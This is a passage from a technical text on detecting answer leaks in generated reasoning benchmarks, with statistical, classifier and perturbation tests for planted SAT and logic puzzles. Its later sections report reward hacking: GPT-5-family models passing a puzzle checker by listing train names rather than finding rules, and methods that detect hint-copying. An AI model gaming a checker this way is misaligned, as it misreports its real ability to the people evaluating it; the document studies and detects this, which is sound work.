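The damage is still detectable. In an intact proof, such as P, P → Q and Q → R with R as the candidate, a fact or another rule establishes every statement that a rule needs. If the generator deletes P → Q, Q appears as a condition but nothing establishes it. If it reverses a sign instead, the same word appears both with and without "not". A solver can find such mismatches by comparing words, then follow the rules from there to a candidate and eliminate it. In a simple chain, this path is on average about half as long as the full proof. The distracting rules create some false leads. In versions with "or", intact proofs can also contain a word both with and without "not", which helps to hide reversed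 statements but not deleted ones.

Choosing the damage at random also makes some wrong candidates easy to eliminate. A chain of depth 8 consists of eight rules and one fact, so the missing piece is among the four rules nearest the candidate in four cases out of nine. If we ignore the distracting rules, a solver that checked only those four rules for each candidate and guessed among the candidates it couldn't eliminate would score about 43%, compared with 25% for pure guessing. Always deleting the fact at the far end would require a full search, but it would also make the location of the missing piece predictable.

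Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the labels of 1,000 puzzles from every configuration and found no errors. Such a check can't reveal leaks, because a correctly labeled puzzle can still give away its answer.

Their audit of the model's written reasoning is more informative. It covered 1,768 correct answers to puzzles of depth 8 in the richest version of the logic, and found that 89.4% followed from statements the model had already established. The rest may include skipped steps and valid arguments by elimination, but they would also include any answers that relied on the traces of damage. The same training raised the model's score on ZebraLogic, a separate set of logic puzzles, from 64.7% to 75.1%, while training with random rewards did not help. A model that had only learned to spot damaged proofs would be unlikely to improve on those puzzles.

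## Statistical tests on the instances

Statistics computed from the instances can often reveal a leak, while checking that the labels are correct can't. The five tests below need no trained solver. Each starts from a null hypothesis, which describes how the data would look without a leak, and computes a test statistic that should stay within a known range if the hypothesis holds.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Sample needed | Blind spot |
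|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count literals, with the answer | The answer is unrelated to the formula | Literals that agree with the answer | One formula with about 400 clauses | Balanced planting |
| Measure imbalance, without the answer | Signs are fair coin flips | Mean squared imbalance per variable | One formula with about 400 variables | Balanced planting |
| Predict the label from summary features | The features carry no information about the label | Accuracy on new instances | About 10,000 labelled instances | Features nobody listed |
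| Separate planted from reference instances | Both sets have the same distribution | Accuracy on new instances | Thousands of each, small enough to solve | Leaks that both sets share |
| Compare running times | The solver finds both sets equally hard | Ranks of the running times | Dozens to hundreds of each | Traces the solver ignores |

### Counting literals with the answer in hand

Anyone who runs a generator has the planted answers and can check directly whether simple counts point to them. Take a naively planted 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,200 clauses, which has 12,600 literals. If the planted assignment A had nothing to do with the formula, each literal would agree with A with probability 1/2. The expected number of agreeing literals would be 6,300, with a standard deviation of √(12,600/4), or about 56. Under naive planting four literals in seven agree, which makes 7,200.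 The surplus is

(7,200 − 6,300) / 56 ≈ 16

standard deviations.

The three literals in a planted clause aren't independent, because they can't all be false under A. This makes the planted count less variable: the number of true literals per clause has a variance of 24/49, compared with 36/49 for three independent literals with the same bias. The count in a planted formula of this size has a standard deviation of only about 45, so the test will practically never miss one. The standard deviation of 56 doesn't change, because it describes formulas unrelated to A. Measured in those standard deviations, the surplus for L literals is √L/7, which reaches five at about 400 clauses.

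Formulas that hide both A and its complement pass this test, but counting matching pairs of literals detects them. Each clause contains three pairs, and a pair matches if A makes both literals true or both false. In a formula unrelated to A, about half of the 12,600 pairs match, again with a standard deviation of 56. With two hidden assignments, only a third match, or 4,200 pairs, which is 37 standard deviations below the expected number.

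A deviation doesn't prove that anyone planted A. Every solution makes at least one literal true in each clause, so even one that a solver found for an unplanted formula will deviate in its single literals, its pairs or its triples. A deviation is a leak only if a solver can use it without already having the answer.

### Measuring imbalance without the answer

Without A, one can still count how often each variable appears plain and how often it appears negated. Let D be the difference between the two counts for a variable. If the sign of every literal is a fair coin flip, which is the null hypothesis, D² averages k for a variable with k occurrences. Its average over all variables is then 12.6, the mean number of occurrences per variable.

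In a naively planted formula, 4/7 of a variable's signs agree with A and 3/7 disagree, a lead of 1/7. This raises the average of D² to k + k(k − 1)/49. The number of occurrences roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean 12.6, for which k(k − 1) averages 12.6². The mean of D² over all variables is therefore about

12.6 + 12.6²/49 ≈ 15.8.

Under the null hypothesis, D² has a variance of 2 · 12.6² + 12.6, or about 330, for a single variable. The mean over 1,000 variables then has a standard deviation of √(330/1,000), or about 0.57. The surplus of 3.24 is 5.6 times as large. (The occurrences always add up to 12,600, and allowing for this raises the figure slightly, to 5.7.)

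The surplus, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of variables. It is only 1.8 standard deviations for a formula with 100 variables, so a tester would have to pool about ten such formulas to match the surplus of one with 1,000. At this density, a test with a 5% false positive rate needs formulas with about 400 variables to catch 95% of the naively planted ones.

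Because the test squares the imbalance, it also catches deceptive formulas, whose literals disagree with A more often than they agree. For q = 0.3, the surplus is about 6.5 standard deviations. The test misses formulas with balanced literals, where exploiting the biased pairs takes something like the spectral algorithm.

### Predicting the label from summary features

In a dataset of yes/no questions, the simplest check is to train a small classifier on summary features, such as the number of clauses, the average degree or the length of the text. If these carry no information about the label, the classifier will be right half the time on balanced data. With 10,000 test instances, its accuracy has a standard error of

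√(0.5 · 0.5 / 10,000) = 0.005,

or half a percentage point. An accuracy of 51.5% is then three standard errors above chance.

Correlations are a useful first check. For one set of generated logic puzzles, *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.416 between the label and the number of rules, the same feature that leaked in SimpleLogic. If the counts are roughly normal and the labels balanced, guessing from the number of rules alone would be about 68% accurate. But the paper also notes that a low correlation excludes only simple linear rules. If the answer were "yes" for puzzles with very few or very many rules and "no" for the rest, the correlation could be zero, even though a decision tree would easily find the pattern.

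*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on a generator of questions about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. The generator fixes an answer by construction, such as whether the system can get stuck, and then adds distracting parts that don't change it. It also renumbers all the parts at random to hide the order in which it built them. Koussios and colleagues found that simple surface statistics did not reliably separate the labels. However, each difficulty level has only 200 questions about getting stuck, which gives a measured accuracy a standard error of 3.5 points, so the check could easily miss a leak that raises accuracy by five points. The generator is public, so anyone can repeat the check on more questions.

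If a benchmark has no public generator, the classifier has to be trained on the test questions themselves. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) split the questions into five parts, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and repeated this until every question had a prediction. They used questions about images and videos, and gave the classifier everything except the image or video. On one video benchmark, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) scored 43.0%, against 34.0% for always choosing the most frequent answer. More than half of the correct answers to that benchmark's counting questions were "2".

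Brown and colleagues point out that such a score is only a lower bound, because a stronger classifier might score higher. For planted problems, the same part of the data split should contain all closely related instances, such as NeuroSAT's twins or queries rewritten from one seed.

### Accuracy above chance without a leak

Some features predict the answer even in instances with no planted answer. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) generated random 3-SAT formulas at the density where half of them have a solution. They computed 61 fast-to-calculate features, left out any that could solve a formula outright, and trained random forests to predict satisfiability. Accuracy was between 68% and 76% for every size from 100 to 600 variables, although a complete solver took a median of ten hours on the largest formulas.

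Two features provided most of the predictive power. One came from a relaxed version of the problem in which variables may take values between true and false. The other was the average imbalance between plain and negated occurrences of each variable. A decision tree with only three leaves, trained on 100-variable formulas, scored above 65% at every size using these two features.

The imbalance is closely related to the statistic in the previous test. Random formulas that happen to be satisfiable are more unbalanced than those that aren't, so a tester who compares planted formulas with all random formulas will attribute to planting some of the effect of having a solution. The same applies to classifier accuracy. If a classifier scores 72% on both a generator's formulas and random ones of the same size and density, the generator may have added no clues to the answer. A score of 95% on the generator's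 formulas would suggest that it had added some.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes a stricter view of language tasks, treating any correlation between a single word and the label as spurious. That is reasonable for testing whether a model understands whole sentences. It would be too strict for SAT, where a formula really is easier to satisfy if each variable appears mostly with one sign.

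### Testing many features at once

Testing features one at a time shows which of them leak, but it also produces false alarms. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in a set of sentence pairs with three labels. For a word that occurs n times, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label and p₀ the share expected by chance. The statistic is

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

At a significance level of 1%, about 280 harmless words would fail the test by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A word then fails only if it deviates by at least about five standard deviations. Many words still failed, including common ones such as "for" and "to" that appear only slightly more often with one label.

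Their model of how such biases arise fits generators well. Suppose that a feature is unrelated to the label at first, but someone discards a share r of the instances that have the feature and the answer "no". The share of "yes" answers among the remaining instances with the feature becomes 1/(2 − r). Discarding one in ten raises this share from 50% to 52.6%, and detecting that change at five standard deviations takes about 9,000 instances with the feature. Drawing more data from the same process doesn't reduce the bias, and it gives a model more evidence to learn the bias from.

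A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it reports. *UNMASK* (2026) uses it to screen possible shortcuts in text classification. All ten features it selected were significant, but they varied widely in how often they occurred. One pattern of contradictory words multiplied the odds of its label by ten but occurred in only 1% of examples, while word overlap multiplied the odds by 3.5 and occurred in 88%. A designer with limited time would do better to start with word overlap.

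A classifier that uses all features together needs no such correction if the tester evaluates it once on new instances, because that is a single test. A tester who tries twenty classifiers and reports the best must correct for twenty tests.

### Separating planted from reference instances

The previous tests require someone to list suspicious features. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe a method that lets a classifier look for differences by itself:

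1. Collect equal numbers of planted and reference instances and label each by its source.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test instances.
5. Compare the result with chance. If both sources have the same distribution, accuracy on n test instances is approximately normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

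If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the probability of detecting a difference at significance level α is roughly

Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) ).

If the classifier's true accuracy is 52% and the significance level is 5%, the test has a power of 35% with 1,000 test instances and 99% with 10,000. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a flexible classifier can find subtler differences but needs more training data, which leaves fewer instances for the test.

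Accuracy also ignores some of what a classifier has learned. If a classifier gives planted instances a 61% chance of being planted and reference instances 58%, it labels everything planted and gets 50% accuracy, even though its probabilities rank the two groups correctly. *Conformal C2ST* (2025) builds a test on the ranking, which keeps most of its power when the classifier's probabilities are inaccurate.

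Shuffling the labels can replace the normal approximation. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026) gives the usual formula for the p-value. The tester computes the statistic for the true labels and for B random relabellings. If b of the relabellings score at least as high as the true labels, the p-value is (1 + b)/(B + 1), so 999 relabellings can give a value as low as 0.001. According to the paper, the formula doesn't cover choices made to favour the true labels. A tester who picks the best of several classifiers has to repeat the selection for every relabelling.

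### Where the reference instances come from

To build a fair reference set for planted SAT formulas, the tester draws random formulas with the same number of variables and clauses, runs a complete solver on them and keeps those with a solution. Filtering with local search would be faster, but it would keep only the formulas that are easy for local search.

The solver's running time limits how large the formulas can be. In the experiments by Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, the median running time grew by a factor of about 2.3 for every 25 variables beyond 200. Working backwards from ten hours at 600 variables gives between one and two seconds at 300. At the threshold, getting 10,000 satisfiable formulas means testing about 20,000 random ones. Going by the medians, this would take about nine hours at 300 variables and 200,000 hours at 600 on the same hardware.

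A leak that is obvious in large instances may be hard to detect in small ones. The imbalance in naively planted formulas is 1.8 standard deviations at 100 variables, but 18 at 10,000. It is therefore worth testing several sizes to see whether the classifier's accuracy rises with size.

### A difference need not reveal the answer

Planted and reference instances can differ in ways that don't help a solver. Naive planting favours formulas with many solutions, so a classifier might recognise planted formulas by how loosely constrained they are, without finding any clue to their solutions.

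Naive planting makes hardly any difference in model RB, a family of constraint problems that Xu, Boussemart and colleagues study in *A Simple Model to Generate Hard Satisfiable Instances*. Each variable in model RB has many possible values instead of two, and the number of values grows with the number of variables. Planting makes an instance with N solutions N/E[N] times as likely to come up, where E[N] is the average number of solutions. If nearly all instances have about the same number of solutions, this factor is close to 1.

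The ratio E[N²]/E[N]² measures how much the number of solutions varies. For 3-SAT it grows exponentially with the number of variables. For model RB it tends to 1 below the threshold at which solutions disappear. A general inequality then limits every possible test, however slow. On equal numbers of planted and unplanted instances, its accuracy is at most

1/2 + √(E[N²]/E[N]² − 1) / 4,

which is 52.5% for a ratio of 1.01. *Hiding solutions in model RB* (2021) proves that planted and unplanted instances have the same distribution in the limit of large instances.

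Instances that pass this test may still contain a shortcut, because the reference instances may contain the same one. In SimpleLogic, the number of rules predicts the answer even when nobody plants an answer, so a generator that matched the reference distribution perfectly would reproduce that shortcut.

### Comparing running times

The last test compares how much effort an existing solver needs on planted instances and on reference instances of the same size. If planting has changed nothing that affects the solver, the effort should be about the same. Measuring effort in decisions or flips avoids differences between computers. Running times often vary by orders of magnitude, so it is better to compare ranks than averages, and runs that hit the time limit can share the highest rank.

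A suitable statistic is the share of pairs, each with one planted and one reference instance, in which the planted instance takes less effort. Under the null hypothesis, this share is 50%. With 25 instances of each kind, the standard error is about 8 points, so the test would usually miss a share of 55%. Detecting that share reliably takes about 700 instances of each kind. Achlioptas and colleagues needed only 25 formulas per setting because naive planting reduced zChaff's effort by factors of a hundred or more.

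The instances in both sets should also have solutions. In those zChaff experiments, the random formulas had none, so the solver had to prove each one unsatisfiable, while on a planted formula it could stop at the first solution. Xu, Boussemart and colleagues removed the unsatisfiable instances before running local search on model RB. Planted and unplanted instances then took similar effort to solve, as they did with a systematic solver.

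The test should use more than one solver, because naively planted formulas were about as hard for the solver Satz as random ones. It should also check whether planted formulas are either easier or harder than random ones, because some formulas that give away their answers, such as the deceptive ones by Jia and colleagues, slow local search down.

### Size as a confounder

Size can create or hide a difference in any of these comparisons. Hen's factoring formulas from April 2026 make this easy to see, because their size before simplification follows exactly from the number of bits in the two primes. Multiplying two d-bit numbers on paper produces d² products of single bits, arranged in columns. Hen's generator adds up each column two bits at a time, and every addition sends a carry to the next column, where it causes another addition. In total there are d²(d − 1)²/2 additions. Each introduces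 two variables and seven clauses, so the formula has

2d + d² + d²(d − 1)² variables and 3d² + 7d²(d − 1)²/2 clauses.

The number of variables is 423,228 for d = 26 and 493,587 for d = 27, so a classifier could use it to identify d without error. Each added bit doubles the running time, so a planted set with one more bit than its reference set would look twice as hard because of that bit alone.

When both primes have d bits, d reveals almost nothing, because the length of the product already implies it. But when the primes have different lengths, the layout of the variables before simplification reveals the length of each, and if one has 10 bits, only 75 primes are left to try.

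Simplification makes the sizes less regular, because the number of variables and clauses it removes depends on the product. For 143 = 11 × 13, it reduces 168 variables to 29 and 552 clauses to 102. A tester should match instances by their size after simplification, since the solver works on the simplified instance.

The simplifier must also work from the product alone. In a worked example, Hen mentions simplifications that follow from a bit being 0 in the planted solution, which a solver could not know. The final formula still leaves that bit open, so its value doesn't seem to have leaked. Running the simplifier without access to the primes and comparing the output would show whether anything leaked, without statistics.

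Matching instances by size can also hide a leak. If a generator makes its "yes" instances larger, size gives away the answer, but a test on instances of equal size won't detect this. The tester should therefore compare sizes before matching.

### What a passed test shows

Passing a test rules out only differences that its statistic can measure and that are strong enough for it to detect. The second limit is easy to underestimate, as a result in *Sharp Low-Degree Thresholds for Planted-vs-Planted Testing* (Skeja, Gutiérrez Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. The data are a large table of random numbers with hidden groups of rows and matching columns. Entries whose row and column belong to the same group are higher on average. The task is to decide which of two possible numbers of groups the table has. Both possibilities produce planted instances, so a comparison with unplanted ones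 would not address the question.

Suppose the table has 10,000 rows and columns and hides either one group of about 100 members, whose entries are raised by λ, or two groups of about 50, whose entries are raised by 2λ. The expected total of the table is the same in both cases, and so is the expected total of each member's row. More generally, Skeja and colleagues show that all tree-shaped patterns have the same average in both cases. The averages first differ for patterns that contain a cycle.

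If ρ is the share of rows that belong to any group, low-degree polynomials can distinguish the two cases with vanishing error only when λ exceeds

1 / (ρ√(en)),

or about 0.61 in this example. The threshold is the same for any two numbers of groups, so telling 1 from 100 is no easier in this sense than telling 99 from 100. It also equals the threshold at which such polynomials can find the members of a single group.

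Doing better than chance is much easier. Each diagonal entry counts as a row paired with itself, and the expected sum of the diagonal is 100λ with one group and 200λ with two. Noise gives the sum a standard deviation of about 100. At λ = 0.5, which is below the threshold, the two cases differ by half a standard deviation, and a rule that uses only this sum would be right about 60% of the time. A tester would find no low-degree polynomial that reliably separates the two answers, even though a solver could use this sum to gain ten percentage points over chance. On 10,000 instances, that gain is 20 standard errors.

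Results of this kind also cover only one class of methods. Gaussian elimination, for example, still breaks the formulas in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* unless they contain noise. A tester who knows how a generator works should therefore try the attack that fits it. Turning each clause of a random 3-SAT formula with 1,000 variables and 4,200 clauses into a parity equation gives a system that has a solution with probability at most 2^−3200. For a noiseless parity-planted formula, the system always has a solution, so one run of elimination detects planting that the imbalance test would miss.

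## Tests on the trained solver

A leak affects a solver's score only if the solver uses it. Some networks represent a feature internally without using it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe. A simple classifier that read a model's activations perfectly separated legal boards from boards that can't occur in a game, yet the model played the same way on both. To find out what a solver uses, a tester has to change the input and see whether the solver's answers change.

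### Building a second generator

A cross-generator test measures how well a solver trained on one generator's instances performs on another generator's instances of the same problem. Researchers noticed the failures of the neural integrators, the query containment network and the SimpleLogic models this way. Geisler and colleagues warn that many studies of neural solvers use the same, possibly flawed, generator for training and testing.

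The second generator should differ in the step that may have caused the leak. If the first one plants answers, the second can draw random instances and label them with a solver. Changing only a setting, such as the number of variables, would leave the leak in place. Sizes, notation and the balance of answers should stay the same, since changing any of them could lower the score by itself.

When there are several generators, the tester trains one network on each and one on a mixture, then tests every network on new instances from every generator. The results go into a table with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. A low score is more informative if another network does well on the same test set, because that shows the test set isn't simply too hard. Small differences between scores mean little without repeated training, because scores vary from run to run. In *Structure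 based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation* (Fu, Tompkins and colleagues, 2025), accuracy on unfamiliar formulas had a standard deviation of up to 4.6 points across three training runs.

The same paper contains a striking failure. When a conventional SAT solver reaches a dead end, it records a new clause that stops it from repeating the mistake. These learned clauses follow from the formula, so adding them doesn't change the answer. Fu and colleagues added them to SR formulas, which made the formulas about 16% longer, and trained NeuroSAT on the result. They then tested it on other families with and without learned clauses:

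| Test formulas | Accuracy with learned clauses (%) | Accuracy without (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | 99.9 | 50.0 |
| Graph colouring | 94.4 | 57.4 |
| Community structure | 70.4 | 50.0 |
| Vertex cover | 58.9 | 56.0 |

Fu and colleagues suggest that the learned clauses changed the formulas' fractal dimension, a measure of self-similarity. A leak seems a simpler explanation. An unsatisfiable formula's learned clauses amount to a proof that it is unsatisfiable. Anyone who has them all can reach a contradiction by following forced values, which means making a literal true whenever every other literal in its clause is false. This never leads to a contradiction in a satisfiable formula. A network that had learned only to follow forced values would find few contradictions without the learned clauses, so it would call almost every formula satisfiable and score about 50%.

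Unfamiliar data alone can't easily explain the 50%, because a different graph network, trained on SR formulas without learned clauses, correctly classified between 88% and 94% of the plain 3-SAT formulas.

### Ruling out difficulty and unfamiliarity

If one test set is easier than the other, a solver can seem to use a shortcut when it doesn't, or the difference can hide a shortcut it does use. Fu and colleagues trained NeuroSAT on random 3-SAT formulas with a clause density of about 4.7. It scored 95.5% at that density, but 97.6% at 3.5 and 99.4% at 6, where the formulas are easier. A tester can match the two test sets by how much effort a conventional solver needs.

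Chance levels also have to match, or the tester has to correct for them. Nagar and Tan's best model chose a best move in 83.1% of tic-tac-toe positions with at most two legal moves, and in 63.6% of positions with at least five. Random legal moves would have scored 76.0% and 39.2%. If a is the accuracy and c the chance level, the share of the possible improvement that the model achieved is

(a − c) / (1 − c),

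which is about 30% for the positions with few moves and 40% for those with many. The model was more skilled at the positions on which it scored lower.

Training on a few examples from the second generator can show whether the solver lacks the skill or fails only because its original training data was different. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, tried this on networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The networks did badly when the second sentence ended with an irrelevant phrase such as "and true is true". After training on 100 such examples, one network recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy and still did well on the original test. Extra examples barely helped with misspelt sentences, which suggests a weakness in the network itself.

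A quick recovery doesn't prove that the solver had never used a shortcut. The irrelevant phrase misled the networks because they relied too heavily on words that the two sentences shared, and 100 examples were enough to correct this. The solver may also pick up a new shortcut from the added examples. On questions about numbers, one of the networks recovered completely after 100 examples but got worse on the original test. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules correctly answered over 80% of these questions, so the network had probably not learned arithmetic. Testing the solver on problems from a third generator can check for a new shortcut of this kind.

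A solver known to be correct is a useful control, because if its answers differ from the labels, the second generator is faulty. Ideally, the control is also the same kind of network as the solver under test, like the hand-written BERT for SimpleLogic.

Even equal scores on every generator don't rule out a shortcut, because the generators may share a leak, as the two SimpleLogic generators did.

### Changes that must not alter the answer

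A tester can also alter the instances of a single generator. Three changes to a SAT formula never affect whether it is satisfiable:

- **Renaming the variables** exposes a solver that relies on names or numbering.
- **Reordering the clauses and literals** exposes one that relies on position, such as the flipped literal in NeuroSAT's training pairs.
- **Flipping a variable's sign throughout**, so that x becomes ¬x and ¬x becomes x, exposes one that relies on a preferred truth value. This would matter if a generator always planted the assignment in which everything is true.

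Majority vote passes all three tests, even though it is a shortcut on naively planted formulas. Flipping a variable's sign swaps its two literal counts, so the vote changes too. NeuroSAT's design guarantees that it also passes. These tests therefore can't detect leaks through literal counts.

For language models, *LGMT* (2026) rewrites logic problems without changing their meaning and counts any change in the model's answer as a violation. This test doesn't require the right answer, but a model that gives the same wrong answer to every version will pass.

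A violation doesn't always mean there is a leak. When Nagar and Tan replaced the symbols X and O with random characters, their models' accuracy fell slightly. When they drew the board as a text diagram instead of describing it in sentences, their best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44%, but the model may have had trouble reading the diagram. On rotated or mirrored copies of a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a position can have several best moves.

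### Changes that must alter the answer

A solver that always answers "yes" passes every test in which a change to the problem leaves the correct answer the same, so a tester also needs changes that reverse the answer. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the CheckList test suite includes both kinds of test, as "invariance" and "directional expectation" tests. If the tester pairs each problem with a version that has the opposite answer and gives credit only when the solver gets both right, a solver that always gives the same answer scores zero.

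Geisler and colleagues note that adding a few contradictory clauses makes any formula unsatisfiable. But a network may learn to recognise the contradiction itself, as one did in Selsam and colleagues' experiment. If a formula has exactly one solution, adding a single clause that this solution violates also makes the formula unsatisfiable and is less conspicuous. Similarly, in a rule-chaining puzzle, deleting a rule that every proof of the query needs makes the query unprovable.

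Geisler and colleagues also found a way to change the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, without having to solve it again. Suppose P and Q are neighbours on the shortest tour, and d is the distance between two cities. Adding a new city Z between them lengthens the tour by

d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q).

If the detour to Z is shorter between P and Q than between any other two cities, the new shortest tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q. Any other tour has a detour to Z that is at least as long, and removing Z from that tour leaves a tour of the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old shortest tour.

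The tester can choose such changes at random or search for the most damaging ones. Changes found by searching lower accuracy far more, as Geisler and colleagues showed in their attacks on NeuroSAT. Random changes are better for measuring reliance on a particular leak, because a search can find changes that lower accuracy through some other weakness.

### Comparing accuracy before and after

When a solver answers each instance before and after a change, the two accuracies are not independent. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend McNemar's test, a method from 1947 that uses only the instances on which the result changed. Let b be the number that the solver got right before and wrong after, and c the number that it got wrong before and right after. If the change makes no difference to accuracy, b and c should be about equal, and

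(b − c)² / (b + c)

approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

Suppose a tester renames the variables in 1,000 formulas:

| | Right after renaming | Wrong after renaming |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 865 | 35 |
| **Wrong before** | 15 | 85 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, with 35 answers changing from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. McNemar's statistic is (35 − 15)²/50 = 8, well above the usual 5% threshold of 3.84. The exact probability of getting at least 35 heads in 50 fair coin flips is 0.3%, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance.

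If the tester treated the two accuracies as independent, the standard error of their difference would be 1.4 points. The 2-point drop would then be 1.4 standard errors, and the tester would probably dismiss it. Accounting for the pairing reduces the standard error to √50/1,000, or 0.7 points, so the drop is 2.8 standard errors.

The exact version also works on small samples. An example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 instances. One method wins eight, the other wins one, and they tie on the other 11. Nine fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, 3.9% of the time.

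The tester should include the instances that the solver got wrong at first. Otherwise c must be zero, and random variation alone will look like a drop. Kübler and colleagues point out that rounding errors can make language models give different answers to the same input, even at settings meant to prevent this. Running the unchanged instances twice shows how many answers change for this reason. Ten renamed copies of one formula don't count as ten independent instances.

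### Removing or reversing a suspected feature

To test for a particular shortcut, a tester can balance the feature it relies on in the test set, so that the feature no longer predicts the answer, or reverse it, so that it predicts the wrong answer. For example, if long formulas are usually satisfiable in the training data, a reversed test set contains mostly long formulas that are unsatisfiable and short ones that are satisfiable.

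Suppose a solver follows the feature on a share s of instances and solves the rest correctly. If the feature points to the right answer with probability p, the solver's accuracy is

1 − s(1 − p).

With s = 0.2 and p = 0.8, the solver scores 96%. Balancing lowers p to 0.5 and the score to 90%, while reversing lowers p to 0.2 and the score to 84%. Reversing doubles the drop from 6 points to 12, so the tester needs about a quarter as many instances to detect it. Dividing the 12-point drop by 2p − 1, which is 0.6 for the original p, gives the 20% of instances on which the solver used the shortcut.

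Real solvers mix shortcuts with other methods, so this gives only a rough estimate. The altered test may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. A solver trained on balanced data can serve as a control, as it did for SimpleLogic.

A tester can remove the literal bias from a naively planted 3-SAT formula by adding clauses. Under the planted assignment, seven naively planted clauses contain on average three more true literals than false ones. Adding three clauses with exactly one true literal apiece for every seven original clauses cancels this surplus, and the planted assignment still satisfies the formula. The extra clauses also raise the density, so the tester should compare against a control made by adding the same number of naively planted clauses to the original formula. If the solver does much worse on the balanced version than on the control, it probably relied on literal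 counts. Local search also benefits from the bias, so the tester should run a conventional solver on both versions for comparison.

Reversal can also show which individual answers came from a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) disguised the correct answer to each maths question as the question's ID number and trained language models to answer the questions. To see whether a model had copied the number, they replaced it with a wrong one. They consider this stricter than removing the number. A model that usually copies the number might still solve the problem without it, but if it copies a wrong number, the copying shows in its answer.

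### Trains listed by name

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, April 2026) used renaming to expose a shortcut that had passed as correct reasoning. Each of its puzzles describes several trains and their cars, and states which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the usual checker applies the model's rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the results with the stated directions.

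Some models listed items by name instead of looking for a general rule. GPT-5-mini answered one puzzle by listing the eastbound trains, from train0 to train9. GPT-5 wrote its list as a rule that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars. Both answers passed the checker.

Helff and colleagues then renamed every train and car, left properties such as colour unchanged, and tested the same answer on the renamed puzzle. Renaming breaks an answer that lists the old names, but not a rule about red cars. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original puzzle and failed on the renamed one. The model answers only once, so random variation between its answers can't affect the result.

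The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, Helff and colleagues found 40 shortcuts at levels 1 to 10 and 458 at levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high, so more time to think led to more shortcuts. The smallest GPT-5 model, GPT-5-nano, accounted for almost three quarters of the total. On the 250 puzzles at levels 16 to 20, the original checker would even have ranked it above GPT-5:

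| Model | Solved with a real rule (%) | Shortcuts (%) | Accepted by the original checker (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0.4 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44 | 24 | 68 |
| GPT-5-nano | 3 | 74 | 77 |

Models trained without verifiable rewards produced no shortcuts, though Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. A model receives these rewards whenever an automatic checker accepts its answer. Two Olmo-3 models trained with verifiable rewards also produced no shortcuts, but Olmo-3.1, which had longer training of the same kind, produced 13.

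A training experiment gives more direct evidence of the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker and one with a renaming-proof checker. In the run with the original checker, the model's reward began to diverge around step 250 from what the renaming-proof checker would have given, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run with each checker, but the runs differed only in the checker.

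The puzzles have to state the directions of the trains, because the rule must explain those examples. The checker then tested each answer on the same examples, so copying them was enough to pass. This was not a planting bias, since even a generator with no statistical leak would have had the same problem.

Renaming catches only answers that depend on names. A model could instead list the full set of properties of each eastbound train, joined with "or". This answer would still pass after renaming, although it is hardly more of a rule than a list of names. Testing answers on trains that the puzzle doesn't show would catch both kinds of list.

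### Early commitment to an answer

A model that uses a shortcut may be able to give its answer before it has done the reasoning. Wang and colleagues based a detection method, TRACE, on this idea. It cuts off a language model's written reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and measures how often a checker accepts the answer. The earlier the model succeeds, the higher the response scores. TRACE flags a response as suspicious if it scores above the same model's average before training.

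Two methods from 2026 need no checker. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Commitment Latency*, gave a small language model 50 school maths problems, once without a hint and once with the answer as a hint. They cut off its reasoning every 30 tokens (short pieces of text) and had it answer immediately five times at each cut. The model counted as committed at the first cut where at least four of the five answers matched its final answer. The median commitment point was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. The model committed later without the hint in 43 of the 50 pairs.

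The scores can also separate individual responses. The time of commitment correctly ranks a random response with a hint against one without, with a probability of about 0.88, where 0.5 would be chance. This rose to 0.93 on the 40 problems the model solved both with and without the hint, so the method doesn't merely detect wrong answers. It failed on the four hinted problems the model got wrong, where it typically committed at the very end.

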